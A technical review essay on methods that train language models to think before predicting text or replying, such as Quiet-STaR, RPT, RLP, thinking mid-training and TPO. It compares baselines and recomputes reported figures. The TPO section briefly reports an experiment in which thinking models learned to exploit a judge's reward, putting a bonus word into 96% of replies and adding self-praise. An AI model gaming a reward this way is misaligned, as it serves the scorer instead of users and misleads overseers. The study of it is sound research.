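On Mistral, the final version writes no thoughts but scores 1.8 points higher than Quiet-STaR with 16-token thoughts, which takes 26 times as long to produce its first token. On Qwen2.5, the final version scores higher than the 8-token model it came from but 3.1 points lower than Quiet-STaR with 16-token thoughts.

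The final version also outperformed the original Mistral when both used chain of thought, scoring 52.4% against 43.3% on GSM8K with six votes. This 9.1-point gain is larger than the 7.1 points that Zelikman and colleagues found with silent thoughts and eight votes, but the two experiments are not directly comparable.

The final model was trained for longer than the others, about 250 steps compared with 100 for Quiet-STaR. To check whether the extra training explained the result, Huang and colleagues ran the thinking stages in reverse, from 8 tokens to 12 to 16. The reversed version ended with 16-token thoughts and still did worse than Fast Quiet-STaR with 8-token thoughts. So the order of the stages matters, and extra training alone does not account for the improvement.

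### Thinking at use, or what training left behind

Huang and colleagues describe thought tokens as the main source of Quiet-STaR's gains, citing the drop in accuracy when the thoughts get shorter. But they trained a separate model for each thought length, as Zelikman and colleagues had done, so the models differ in their training as well as in how much they think when they answer. Their final version answers without thoughts and keeps 9.0 of the 9.7 points that the 8-token version had gained on Mistral, which suggests that much of the gain can come from changes that training made to the model's weights.

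Another of their experiments stayed closer to the original method by skipping the 12- and 8-token stages and applying the no-thought stage directly to Quiet-STaR with 16-token thoughts. The paper reports an average of 38.1, but the four scores it lists average 35.8, which also matches the stated difference from the full method. Quiet-STaR with thoughts had gained 7.2 points over the original Mistral, and 3.8 of those points remained without thoughts after the extra training.

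Mistral is unlikely to have learned much new arithmetic from 200,000 tokens of web text. It may have learned to do more within a single prediction, or it may only have become better at handling the test's format. PIQA offers two choices, so guessing would score 50%, yet the original Mistral scored only 45.9%. This suggests that it struggled with how the questions were presented, and almost any training that fixed this would have raised the score.

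When Huang and colleagues started the no-thought stage from the original Mistral, the result was worse than when they started from either thinking model. So the earlier training with thoughts contributed something that the model could use without them. This doesn't show that the thoughts were necessary, because the original Mistral had also missed 100 to 200 steps of training on the same text.

Two further scores, on the same questions, would largely settle the matter for Quiet-STaR:

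- Mistral after the same number of steps on the same text, without thoughts at any point. The difference between this score and the original model's is the effect of the text.
- The trained Quiet-STaR model with its thoughts switched off. If this score is above the first one, training with thoughts improved the weights. If it is below the score with thoughts on, thinking at the moment of answering helped as well.

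Zelikman and colleagues ran the first control but did not report a number for it. Neither paper reports the second, although it only requires setting the mixing weight to 1. Anyone could try it on the 8-token model that the team released on Hugging Face. However, training optimized the mixed prediction, so the no-thought prediction may do badly alone because the model never had to rely on it. A third test could avoid this problem by replacing the model's thoughts with ones from unrelated questions. *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* describes a similar test that replaced the content of the thoughts with meaningless padding. Scores fell moderately but stayed above those of the base model, so the content accounted for part of the gain and something else for the rest.

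The gain may not divide neatly into two shares, because thinking may help only models trained to do it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares how well models recall facts. Thinking helped consistently in models trained to think, such as the Gemini 3 and GPT-5 families, while prompting other models to reason had mixed effects. The paper calls this pattern suggestive rather than conclusive because the model families differ in many other ways.

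In *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) did isolate how much training with thoughts improves a model's answers without them, though for a different kind of training. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3 8B, a model whose thinking can be switched on or off, on mathematics problems with full written reasoning, and a second copy on the same data with the reasoning removed. They tested both with thinking switched off. On GSM8K, the first copy scored 93.0% and the second 90.0%, compared with 89.9% before fine-tuning. The first copy's outputs were also shorter, at 241 tokens against 300, so longer answers don't explain its 3-point advantage.

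But at 241 tokens, these outputs are far longer than a bare number and contain written working, the same problem that Ariel and colleagues found in other comparisons. On harder problems, the first copy wrote much more working. On the 2024 AIME, it averaged 7,961 tokens with thinking supposedly off and solved 76.6% of the problems in at least one of 16 attempts. When Wu and colleagues added examples without thinking to the training data, the outputs shrank to 1,642 tokens and the score fell to 43.3%, below the starting model's 50.0%. The first copy had probably moved much of its reasoning on those problems from the thought into the answer.

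## Rewarding thoughts on ordinary text: RPT, RLP and thinking mid-training

Like Quiet-STaR, three later methods reward a thought for helping to predict text. They allow thoughts of hundreds or thousands of tokens instead of about 16, and their papers include more baselines.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft Research, introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) in June 2025. Later that year, *RLP*, by Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA, replaced RPT's pass-or-fail reward with a graded one. Meta's thinking mid-training comes from *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), which also describes a way to train models to judge an answer after writing it.

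All three methods have the model think about ordinary text mainly during training. On test questions, the trained models write a normal chain of thought and then answer, unlike Quiet-STaR, which generates a thought before every token of the answer.

### Three rewards for one token

In the earlier apple problem, the text so far is "The cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20, bought 6 more and now has", and the next token is "9".

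In RPT, the model writes a chain of thought and then puts its prediction in a marked box. A program compares the box with the real text:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends where a token ends} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The prediction may span several tokens, so "9 apples" would also earn a reward of 1 if the text continues that way, but "9 app" would not, because it ends inside a token.

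RLP skips the written prediction. After the thought, the program looks up the probability that the model gives to the true token, and compares it with the probability from a copy of the model that has not thought:

$$r = \log \frac{p_\theta(\text{true token} \mid \text{text so far, thought})}{p_\phi(\text{true token} \mid \text{text so far})}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\phi$ is the copy's. This reward, averaged over the possible true continuations, equals the amount by which the thought lowers the ordinary next-token loss.

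In thinking mid-training, the model writes a thought and then a whole continuation. A second language model, the judge, compares the continuation with the original text and returns 1 or 0.

The table shows what three invented thoughts would earn, if the copy without a thought gives "9" a probability of 0.125.

| Thought | Probability of "9" afterwards | RPT | RLP | Meta's judge, on one sampled continuation |
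|---|---|---|---|---|
| "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9" | 0.50 | 1 in half of attempts | +1.39 | "nine apples left": 1 |
| "a small number comes next" | 0.20 | 1 in a fifth of attempts | +0.47 | "5 apples": 0 |
| "23 + 6 = 29" | 0.02 | 1 in a fiftieth of attempts | −1.83 | "29 apples": 0 |

RPT's average reward is the probability that the model writes the true token, which is close to what ordinary next-token training already optimizes. According to *Diversity or Precision?* (2025), next-token training amounts to a reward scheme in which the true token earns the maximum and training pushes all other tokens down uniformly. RPT adds a thought before the prediction, and it also adds chance, because the model earns the reward only if it happens to sample the true token.

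Luck matters most on hard tokens. Suppose the true token has a probability of about 0.05 after each of eight thoughts. All eight predictions will fail about two times in three. The model then learns nothing from that position, because training compares each output with the rest of its group and they all scored zero. RLP would still rank the eight thoughts by the probability each gave the true token. Dong and colleagues tried denser rewards of their own, including one that gave partial credit for a wrong prediction, and found that they performed about as well as the simple match.

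RPT and RLP both score predictions against the exact wording of the text, so a good thought earns little or nothing if the text has "9" and the model expects "nine". A judge model can accept a paraphrase. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, had already used such a judge at the Chinese company Tencent. Their model thinks, predicts the next sentence, and earns 1 if the prediction has the same meaning as the text. At first the judge was too strict because predictions often covered more than one sentence, so the team gave it several of the following sentences to compare against. This method requires running a second model on every attempt and trusting its verdicts.

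Dong and colleagues argue that a model can exploit Quiet-STaR's reward by repeating the target token in its thought. This objection is weak because the model cannot see the target while it thinks. It can only write the target by guessing correctly, and RPT also rewards correct guesses.

### RPT: reasoning about the next token

Dong and colleagues started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek-AI had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. They trained it on OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. The training did not use marked answers, but the text is very different from a random sample of web text.

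Most tokens in a worked solution need no thought. The team looked for the ones that might by running a small model with 1.5 billion parameters over the text and measuring its entropy at each position. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and it is zero when the model is certain. They trained only at positions where the small model was uncertain. At each one, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight responses of up to 8,192 tokens, and the team scored them against each other as in R1-Zero. Training used 256 positions per step for 1,000 steps, or about two million responses in total.

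The next table gives next-token accuracy, in percent, on 200 held-out problems. The labels mark tokens with entropy above 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, so even the "easy" tokens are less predictable than most text.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no thought | 41.90 | 30.03 | 20.65 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, no thought | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, thinking | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
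| RPT-14B, thinking | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

Before RPT, the model lost nearly all its accuracy at predicting the next token when it thought first. In *LoopRPT*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop with Qwen3-1.7B. Thinking first lowered its accuracy from 19.19% to 7.44% on hard tokens and from 47.49% to 10.70% on easy ones.

The task itself is part of the problem. A reasoning model has learned to solve problems, but here it must predict the exact next fragment of someone else's text, including any space in front of it. Dong and colleagues tried seven wordings of the instructions on the untrained model, which was right 3.0% of the time with the wording they used for training and 6.0% with the best one. So the rise from 1.41% to 23.75% largely reflects the model learning an unfamiliar task. The gain over the same model without thoughts, from 20.43% to 23.75%, is more informative.

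Even those 3.3 points don't isolate the effect of thinking, because RPT-14B had also trained on competition solutions and the no-thought model had not. Dong and colleagues trained a copy on the same text by ordinary next-token prediction, but they report its results on a different test, a set of 200 reasoning questions. Its accuracy there fell from 51.2% to 10.7% after this training, and further reinforcement learning raised it only to 13.0%. RPT-14B scored 56.3% before further reinforcement learning and 58.3% after. The copy's drop suggests that training on raw solutions without thoughts had made the model lose its habit of reasoning before it answers. That makes the copy a poor baseline for question answering, though its next-token accuracy would have been the right comparison for the table above.

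RPT-14B's thoughts read like someone filling in a blank. After "we can go over some", it generates "examples", "steps" and "methods" as candidates, then a remark that teaching materials often give examples after formulas, and finally the possibility that a space or a new heading comes next.

On general questions the gain is modest. With thinking on for both models, RPT-14B scored 39.0 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 36.1. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, they scored 71.1 and 68.9. The paper's text gives RPT-14B a lead over the larger R1-Distill-Qwen-32B of 7 points on SuperGPQA and about 22 on MMLU-Pro, but its table lists that model at 37.2 and 56.5, which makes the leads 1.8 and 14.6 points. The larger figures match the leads over R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with thinking off. The 32-billion-parameter model was also tested with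 thinking off.

Writing thousands of tokens to predict one also takes an enormous amount of compute. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, tried to reduce it by giving the model a token budget that shrinks during training and rewarding it for staying close to the budget. They also trained on the easy tokens by ordinary prediction instead of discarding them. They report relative gains of up to 65% in language modelling over earlier methods, with thoughts about a fifth as long.

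### RLP: comparing a thought with no thought

RLP needs no entropy filter because its reward is informative at any position, and it could in principle apply at every token. Hatamizadeh and colleagues instead picked one random token in each document and had the model write 16 thoughts before it, each up to 2,048 tokens long. A typical run of 200 steps with 512 documents per step processed 170 million tokens of text but rewarded thoughts at only about 102,000 of them.

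In one example of the thoughts this produces, a news report about a school ornament competition breaks off at "The four winning classes will". The model generates a plan for the next few words rather than a chain of deductions. The plan describes the article as listing the contest's logistics, predicts a detail such as what the winners receive, and includes a reminder to keep the neutral tone.

The copy that supplies the no-thought baseline follows the model slowly. After every training step,

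$$\phi \leftarrow 0.999\,\phi + 0.001\,\theta$$

so the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the current model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give two reasons. A frozen copy would fall too far behind, and its comparisons would become too easy to win. A copy with no lag would let the reward shrink towards zero and invite degenerate strategies.

However, the copy drops out of the calculation that changes the model. RLP scores each of the $G$ thoughts at a position against the group's average:

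$$A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

The no-thought probability is the same for the whole group, so it cancels, as it did in Quiet-STaR. If the training code follows the published algorithm, the researchers can use the copy to measure whether thinking helps, but it doesn't affect what the model learns. This fits their own test, in which they varied how fast the copy updates over a wide range and the average score stayed between 38.8 and 39.5. They read the results as a peak at 0.999, but the differences could easily be chance.

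RLP therefore shares Quiet-STaR's weakness when every thought makes the prediction worse. Hatamizadeh and colleagues work through a case with rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, where the last thought gains probability even though it does worse than no thought. They argue that shifting probability towards less harmful thoughts raises the average reward, and that repeated steps can eventually make it positive. This shows that the thoughts should improve, but it doesn't guarantee that they will ever do better than no thought.

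RLP and Quiet-STaR both compare predicting after a thought with predicting without one, but RLP has no mixing head, keeps negative scores, adds no ordinary next-token loss, and allows far longer thoughts. Thought length had a large effect. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 34.0 before training. Training with a limit of 64 tokens lowered the average to 11.5, while limits of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens gave 24.7, 38.9 and 42.2. Doubling the limit again added almost nothing. A model trained to stop after 64 tokens probably also stops too early on test questions, so the low scores may be weak evidence about the value of short thoughts themselves.

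### How much of RLP's gain survives a fair baseline

In the main experiment, Hatamizadeh and colleagues used RLP to train a model on a billion tokens of general training text. As a baseline, they trained the same model on the same text by ordinary next-token prediction. They then put all versions through identical post-training, which turns a raw model into one that answers questions. This post-training was supervised training on written reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The table gives average scores in percent on mathematics and science tests.

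| Qwen3-1.7B | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.32 | 39.34 |
| Continued ordinary pretraining | 30.85 | 39.90 |
| RLP | 36.03 | 42.51 |

RLP leads the ordinary baseline by 5.2 points before post-training and 2.6 after it. These averages count mathematics once but science twice, using two ways of scoring the same science tests. The mathematics average also divides the sum of five scores by six. Correcting the divisor raises every figure in the table by about two points and leaves the gaps almost unchanged.

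Most of RLP's lead over ordinary pretraining comes from science. In mathematics, the corrected averages before post-training are 29.2 for the original model, 36.9 after ordinary pretraining and 38.1 after RLP. Ordinary pretraining on the same text, without thoughts, therefore gained 7.7 points, compared with 8.9 for RLP. In science, the ordinary baseline got worse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the baseline's score fell from 50.1 to 42.0, while RLP's rose to 56.1.

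RLP uses more computation than ordinary training on the same text because it also generates 16 long thoughts per document. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on Nemotron-CrossThink, a collection of reasoning questions. RLP used 170 million tokens of it, and they estimated that the same computation would be enough for ordinary training on 6 billion tokens.

| Qwen3-1.7B on Nemotron-CrossThink | Average score |
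|---|---|
| Original model | 34.19 |
| Ordinary training, 170 million tokens | 35.01 |
| Ordinary training, 6 billion tokens | 38.04 |
| RLP, 170 million tokens | 43.36 |

Quiet-STaR lacked this kind of test. Spending the extra computation on ordinary training produced 3.9 of the 9.2 points, which left RLP 5.3 points ahead. The match in computation is approximate, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that it favours the baseline, because generating a token takes about a third of the operations of training on one. But RLP also trains on the thoughts after generating them, which offsets much of that difference.

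The baseline's settings are a bigger concern. Ordinary training used 6 million tokens per update, so it made only about 28 updates on 170 million tokens, while RLP made 200. The larger run had about 1,000 updates, but its peak learning rate was one millionth. Li and colleagues used a rate twenty times higher for supervised training of similar models. A better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap.

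The same team also tested RLP against RPT. On OmniMATH, with equal amounts of input text, RPT raised Qwen3-1.7B's average from 34.0 to 41.7 and RLP raised it to 43.4, although RPT received rewards at many more tokens. On Nemotron-CrossThink, where both received rewards at about the same number of tokens, RLP led by about 7 points. These runs show that RPT can improve a model that has not already learned to reason from R1. However, RLP's developers ran the comparison, and Dong and colleagues had designed RPT for a much larger reasoning model.

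The reported gains are far bigger on Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. The team applied RLP for 250 million tokens to a version that had trained on 19.8 trillion tokens. The original model in the table below had instead continued ordinary training up to 20 trillion tokens.

| Nemotron 12B | Original | RLP | Original, post-trained | RLP, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
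| GSM8K | 72.31 | 85.98 | 94.22 | 94.90 |
| MATH500 | 79.95 | 78.68 | 83.47 | 87.05 |
| AMC23 | 70.63 | 57.19 | 62.19 | 75.00 |
| MMLU | 54.12 | 78.76 | 73.55 | 78.17 |
| GPQA | 25.25 | 39.90 | 41.41 | 48.00 |
| Overall average | 42.81 | 61.32 | 65.31 | 68.09 |

Before post-training, RLP lowered two mathematics scores, MATH500 by 1.3 points and AMC23 (a set of 40 competition problems) by 13.4. Post-training reversed both losses and reduced RLP's overall lead from 18.5 points to 2.8.

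Even the remaining lead depends on the scoring method. When the post-trained models always picked the most probable token, the RLP version led in science, 64.5 to 58.9. When the researchers averaged scores over four sampled answers, it trailed 64.8 to 66.9, with its largest deficit on MMLU-Pro (67.0 to 73.2).

### Thinking mid-training and its teacher

Mid-training is a stage between general pretraining and post-training, in which developers continue training on selected text, usually with more mathematics and code. Meta's method inserts thoughts into that text. It has three stages, followed by ordinary post-training:

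1. A large teacher model, gpt-oss-120b, reads chunks of web and mathematics text and inserts thoughts where it judges them useful. The original words stay as they were.
2. The smaller student model trains on half of this text by next-token prediction. It learns to predict both the original words and the teacher's thoughts, and so also learns where thoughts tend to occur.
3. On the other half, the teacher only marks the places. The student writes its own thought and continuation, and gpt-oss-120b, now acting as judge, compares the continuation with the original. Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more probable.

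Tan and colleagues chose Llama-3-8B as the main student because it had not been through a mid-training stage. They then post-trained it with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 mathematics questions. The table gives average accuracy, from 0 to 1, on four mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The figures here come from the paper's tables, because some figures in its prose are lower and seem to come from an earlier version.

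| Llama-3-8B | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0475 | 0.1197 |
| Trained on raw text | 0.0999 | 0.1645 |
| Trained on text with thoughts | 0.2221 | 0.3480 |
| Text with thoughts, then reinforcement learning | 0.3390 | 0.3837 |

The two supervised runs used the same number of tokens, 10.5 billion, so the teacher's thoughts helped Llama much more than the additional raw text they replaced. Reinforcement learning added only about half a billion tokens, but that figure leaves out most of the compute it used, because the student had to generate every attempt and the 120-billion-parameter judge had to process it.

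In the supervised stage, all the thoughts and their positions came from the teacher, a reasoning model about fifteen times Llama's size. In the reinforcement learning stage, Llama wrote the thoughts, while the teacher chose where to place them and judged each attempt with a yes or no. Before post-training, the two stages appear equally valuable, adding about 0.12 each. After post-training, the full method leads raw text by 0.219, and the supervised stage alone accounts for 0.184 of that lead. By that measure, about five sixths of the lasting gain came from training on the teacher's text.

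The supervised stage may have taught Llama mathematics, or mostly taught it to write out steps before answering, so Llama didn't necessarily learn five sixths of its new skill from the teacher. To tell these apart, one could let Llama write the thoughts for its own training text, as STaR does with questions. One could also train it on an equal amount of the teacher's ordinary worked solutions to see whether placing thoughts inside web text helps more.

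Qwen3-8B, by contrast, got worse after training on text with thoughts, and reinforcement learning then brought it back to roughly where it started. The averages printed in that table don't match its columns. Recomputed from the five scores, they are 0.590 for the original model, 0.474 after raw text, 0.429 after text with thoughts, and 0.595 after a further 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The GSM8K score fell from 0.907 to 0.639, then rose to 0.891.

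The likely reason is that Qwen had already been trained on plenty of written reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier project called OctoThinker in which the same reinforcement learning recipe produced strong gains on Qwen and failed on Llama. The survey attributes this to the large amount of reasoning in Qwen's mid-training text, which meant the model already checked and corrected itself before reinforcement learning began. Meta's large gains on Llama may therefore come mostly from adding a stage that is standard in newer models. The survey lists Llama 3, MiMo and MAI-Thinking-1 as released models with some form of mid-training, but it describes a richer mixture of mathematics and code, not a reward for thoughts about ordinary text.

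### A new ability, or access to an old one

Several starting scores in these experiments are implausibly low. GPQA and MMLU both have four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25. Nemotron scored 25.25 on GPQA, and an earlier version of the same model, trained on 4 trillion tokens, scored 11.6 on MMLU. A model can only score that far below chance if it often fails to give a usable answer.

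Li and colleagues' results show how quickly such scores can recover. Llama-3.2-3B scored 4.2 on MMLU as a raw model and 59.4 after brief supervised training on following instructions. Their reward for predicting sentences then left that score unchanged. They measured all their gains from the model after supervised training, which makes the gains easier to believe. On Qwen3-4B, the sentence reward raised MMLU-Pro from 59.7 to 64.8 and GPQA from 31.3 to 39.4. For mathematics, they had added curated questions and answers to the web text, so the gains there do not come from ordinary text alone.

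RLP's results probably include a similar recovery. Nemotron gained almost 25 points on MMLU from 250 million tokens, after training on 19.8 trillion. It can't have learned that much general knowledge from so little text, but it could have learned to reason its way to an answer and state it clearly. For Qwen3-1.7B, Tang and colleagues list an MMLU score of 62.5 from earlier work, which is higher than the 56.1 it reached after RLP, although the test conditions differ.

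*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) makes this explanation even more plausible. In its experiments, fixing only the first two tokens of a raw model's response could raise its reasoning to the level of the same model after reinforcement learning. Those tokens work as a cue because they preceded written reasoning in the model's training data. A raw model with a good cue would be a much stronger baseline for RPT, RLP and thinking mid-training than a raw model without one.

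Post-training gives every version practice in reasoning and answering, so the leads that remain afterwards are better evidence that a method taught the model something new. RLP keeps a lead of 2.6 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 2.8 on Nemotron. Li and colleagues' method leads by 2.3 points on the 2024 AIME and 1.3 on the 2025 AIME, each less than one problem in thirty. Meta's method has a far larger lead on Llama, 22 points over training on raw text, but it is the only one of the three that started with thoughts from a much stronger model.

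## Thinking before ordinary replies: thought preference optimization

Earlier methods could compare a model's output with a known answer or with the words that came next in a text. A request for a poem or for advice on cactus soil has neither, so Wu, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking LLMs*, had a judge model rate the replies. They published their method, Thought Preference Optimization (TPO), in October 2024, when few models wrote hidden thoughts before ordinary replies.

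### From a hidden thought to a preferred pair

The team started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to answer users directly. TPO then runs in rounds:

1. Give the model a user's instruction and ask it to write its thoughts, then a reply after a fixed marker. A generic prompt leaves the content of the thoughts open, while a specific one asks for a draft and an evaluation of that draft.
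2. Sample eight outputs, each with its own thought and reply.
3. Remove the thoughts and have the judge score the replies.
4. Take the outputs with the best and worst replies, put their thoughts back, and train the model to prefer the first output to the second.
5. Repeat with the improved model and 5,000 new instructions, for up to four rounds.

Step 4 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train on pairs. For a preferred output $o^+$ and a rejected output $o^-$, the loss is

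$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to an output, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy gives to it, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when, relative to the copy, the preferred output becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable. Each output includes both the thought and the reply, so training favours a thought whenever its reply is preferred, whether or not the thought helped.

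Judges tend to prefer long replies. To counter this, the program adjusts each score $s$ by the length $l$ of the reply:

$$s \leftarrow N(s) - \rho N(l)$$

$N$ converts a value to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average for the same instruction. With $\rho = 0.5$, a reply that scores one standard deviation above average but is two standard deviations longer than average gets a corrected score of zero. Without this correction, replies grew about 15% longer in a single round.

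### What the thoughts added

Wu, Lan and colleagues also trained a baseline with the same judge, instructions and loss, but without thoughts. The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 model compares replies to 805 user requests with reference replies. Arena-Hard is a similar test with harder requests.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
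|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct reply | 24.9 | 20.6 |
| Untrained, prompted to think | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| Trained without thoughts | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| Trained with TPO | 52.5 | 37.3 |

Before training, asking the model to think made its replies worse. After training, the thinking model scored about 4 points higher than the baseline on both tests, and it ranked third on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, behind two versions of GPT-4. But the baseline had gained 23.5 points on AlpacaEval without thoughts, so most of TPO's 27.6-point gain could have come from preference training alone.

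The trained scores come from each method's best round. After round four, the thinking model leads the baseline by 2.4 points on AlpacaEval and 5.1 on Arena-Hard. The team tried four combinations of judge, instructions and thought prompt. The thinking model's best round beat the baseline's in all four on AlpacaEval, but in only two on Arena-Hard.

To find out which requests benefit from thinking, Wu, Lan and colleagues sorted new instructions into 20 categories and had GPT-4 compare the two trained models. Thinking produced large gains in marketing, health, and language and translation, which people don't usually regard as reasoning tasks. However, the ranking of categories changed a lot with a different judge or thought prompt. They give mathematics, reasoning, and language and translation as examples of categories with consistent gains.

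Even the gain in mathematics is doubtful. On GSM8K, where a program can check the answers, the original model solved 79.2% of problems and a baseline trained without thoughts solved 77.6%. TPO solved 70.6% with the specific prompt and about 78% with the generic prompt. Only 2.2% of the training instructions involved mathematics, so a loss of skill isn't surprising. But a judge preferred the thinking model's mathematics even though its measured accuracy was no better, which is a reason to be careful about the judge's preferences in categories that no program can check.

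### Reinforcement learning with long thoughts for chat

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) applied the training used for reasoning models to chat. They sampled eight outputs for each of about 7,500 real user requests, scored the replies with a reward model trained on human preferences, and compared each output with its group, as DeepSeek-AI had done for R1-Zero. In most runs, they first fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 examples of thoughts and replies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every thinking model, they trained a baseline on the same replies without the thoughts, then applied the same reinforcement learning to it.

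The table gives average scores on three chat tests: AlpacaEval, a newer version of Arena-Hard, and WildBench.

| Starting model | Trained without thoughts | Trained with thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no fine-tuning first | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no fine-tuning first | 23.5 | 29.0 |

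Thinking helped in all six pairs. The averages overstate the gains somewhat, because WildBench scores run from −100 to 100 and the others from 0 to 100. On a common scale, the largest lead falls from 8.2 points to 6.8.

Outside chat, the results were mixed. The thinking model scored lower in four of the six pairs on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. It also scored lower in three of the four pairs tested on IFEval, which checks whether replies follow rules such as "do not use commas". Reinforcement learning lowered IFEval scores both with and without thinking. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 75.6 to 61.2 without thoughts and to 57.1 with them. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which is poor at detecting whether a reply has obeyed such rules.

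The researchers also varied how much a trained model thought before replying, which Quiet-STaR's developers never did. The Llama model with a chat average of 35.4 wrote about 260 tokens of thought per reply. When the researchers cut its thoughts off before 128 tokens, its average fell to 27.2, below the 32.1 of the model trained without thoughts. When they made it continue past 512 tokens, the average rose to 37.5. The thoughts therefore affected the replies at inference time, although part of the drop may come from interrupting a plan the model had learned to finish.

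Prompting a model to think did not replace this training. When Bhaskar and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, to think first, its AlpacaEval score fell from 42.0 to 21.8. Skill at mathematical reasoning didn't carry over to chat either. A Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning averaged 19.9 across the chat and creative writing tests, compared with 46.8 for the chat-trained thinking model.

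All these chat scores come from model judges, and thinking may just make a model better at learning what those judges reward. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by adding a bonus for any reply that contained the word "absolutely". After 70 steps of training, the word appeared in 96% of the thinking model's replies and 19% of those from the model without thoughts, though the second model caught up by step 100. In the normal runs, self-praise and closing offers to say more increased more in the thinking model's replies, while the other model added more bullet points. In a blind comparison, people also preferred the thinking model's reply to the baseline's in 62% of 50 cases, but the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 75%.

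### Baselines from 2026

Newer experiments suggest that the content of the thoughts matters more than simply having them. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to follow detailed instructions. After the same two stages of training, the model averaged 53.94 with direct answers and 54.01 with free-form thoughts. A version that wrote a checklist of requirements before replying beat the baseline by 3.87 points. That version was also rewarded for satisfying its own checklist, which may account for some of the gain.

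Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *R2-Write* that turning on thinking in Qwen3-8B raised its WritingBench score from 71.2 to 71.8, while its AIME 2025 score rose from 20.9 to 67.3. They had another model label the thoughts and found that, in writing tasks, most set out a plan and few checked or revised a draft.

Liu and colleagues therefore built examples in which a writer model drafts a text, a judge criticises it, and the writer turns the criticism into its own reflections and revises the draft. Training Qwen3-8B on these examples, followed by reinforcement learning, raised its WritingBench score to 82.2, compared with 78.4 for reinforcement learning without the examples. The two runs differ in training data as well as in the kind of thought, but the result is consistent with the idea that ordinary reasoning models lack useful habits for writing.

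Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the effect of the training requests from that of the reward. Reinforcement learning on mathematics with checkable answers raised Qwen3-4B-Base's AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, while training on chat requests with a reward model raised it to 61.2. The two trained models did almost equally well on MATH500. A developer who wants better chat therefore has to reward good chat, and a thinking model trained only on mathematics is a poor test of whether thoughts can improve chat.

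A baseline trained without thoughts may still learn to think. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studied three models during reinforcement learning with thinking switched off. Their replies became longer and more reflective, and their internal activations moved towards those of the thinking mode. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the shift in that direction was 56% as large as the original difference between the two modes. TPO's baseline could also reason in its visible replies, so the comparisons above may understate what thinking contributes.

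### Tasks on which thinking hurts

The harm from thinking is best documented for tasks with precise instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models on two instruction-following benchmarks, and prompting for a chain of thought consistently lowered accuracy on both. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that as researchers allowed longer outputs during reinforcement learning, mathematics scores rose but instruction following declined, possibly because a long thought puts more text between the user's request and the reply, which makes the model more likely to overlook a rule.

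A model can also reach the correct answer partway through a thought and then change it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) examined such cases and found that, in questions about images, the later errors included misread pictures, faulty calculations and faulty logic. TPO's models sometimes did something similar, repeatedly drafting and evaluating before giving a wrong reply or none.

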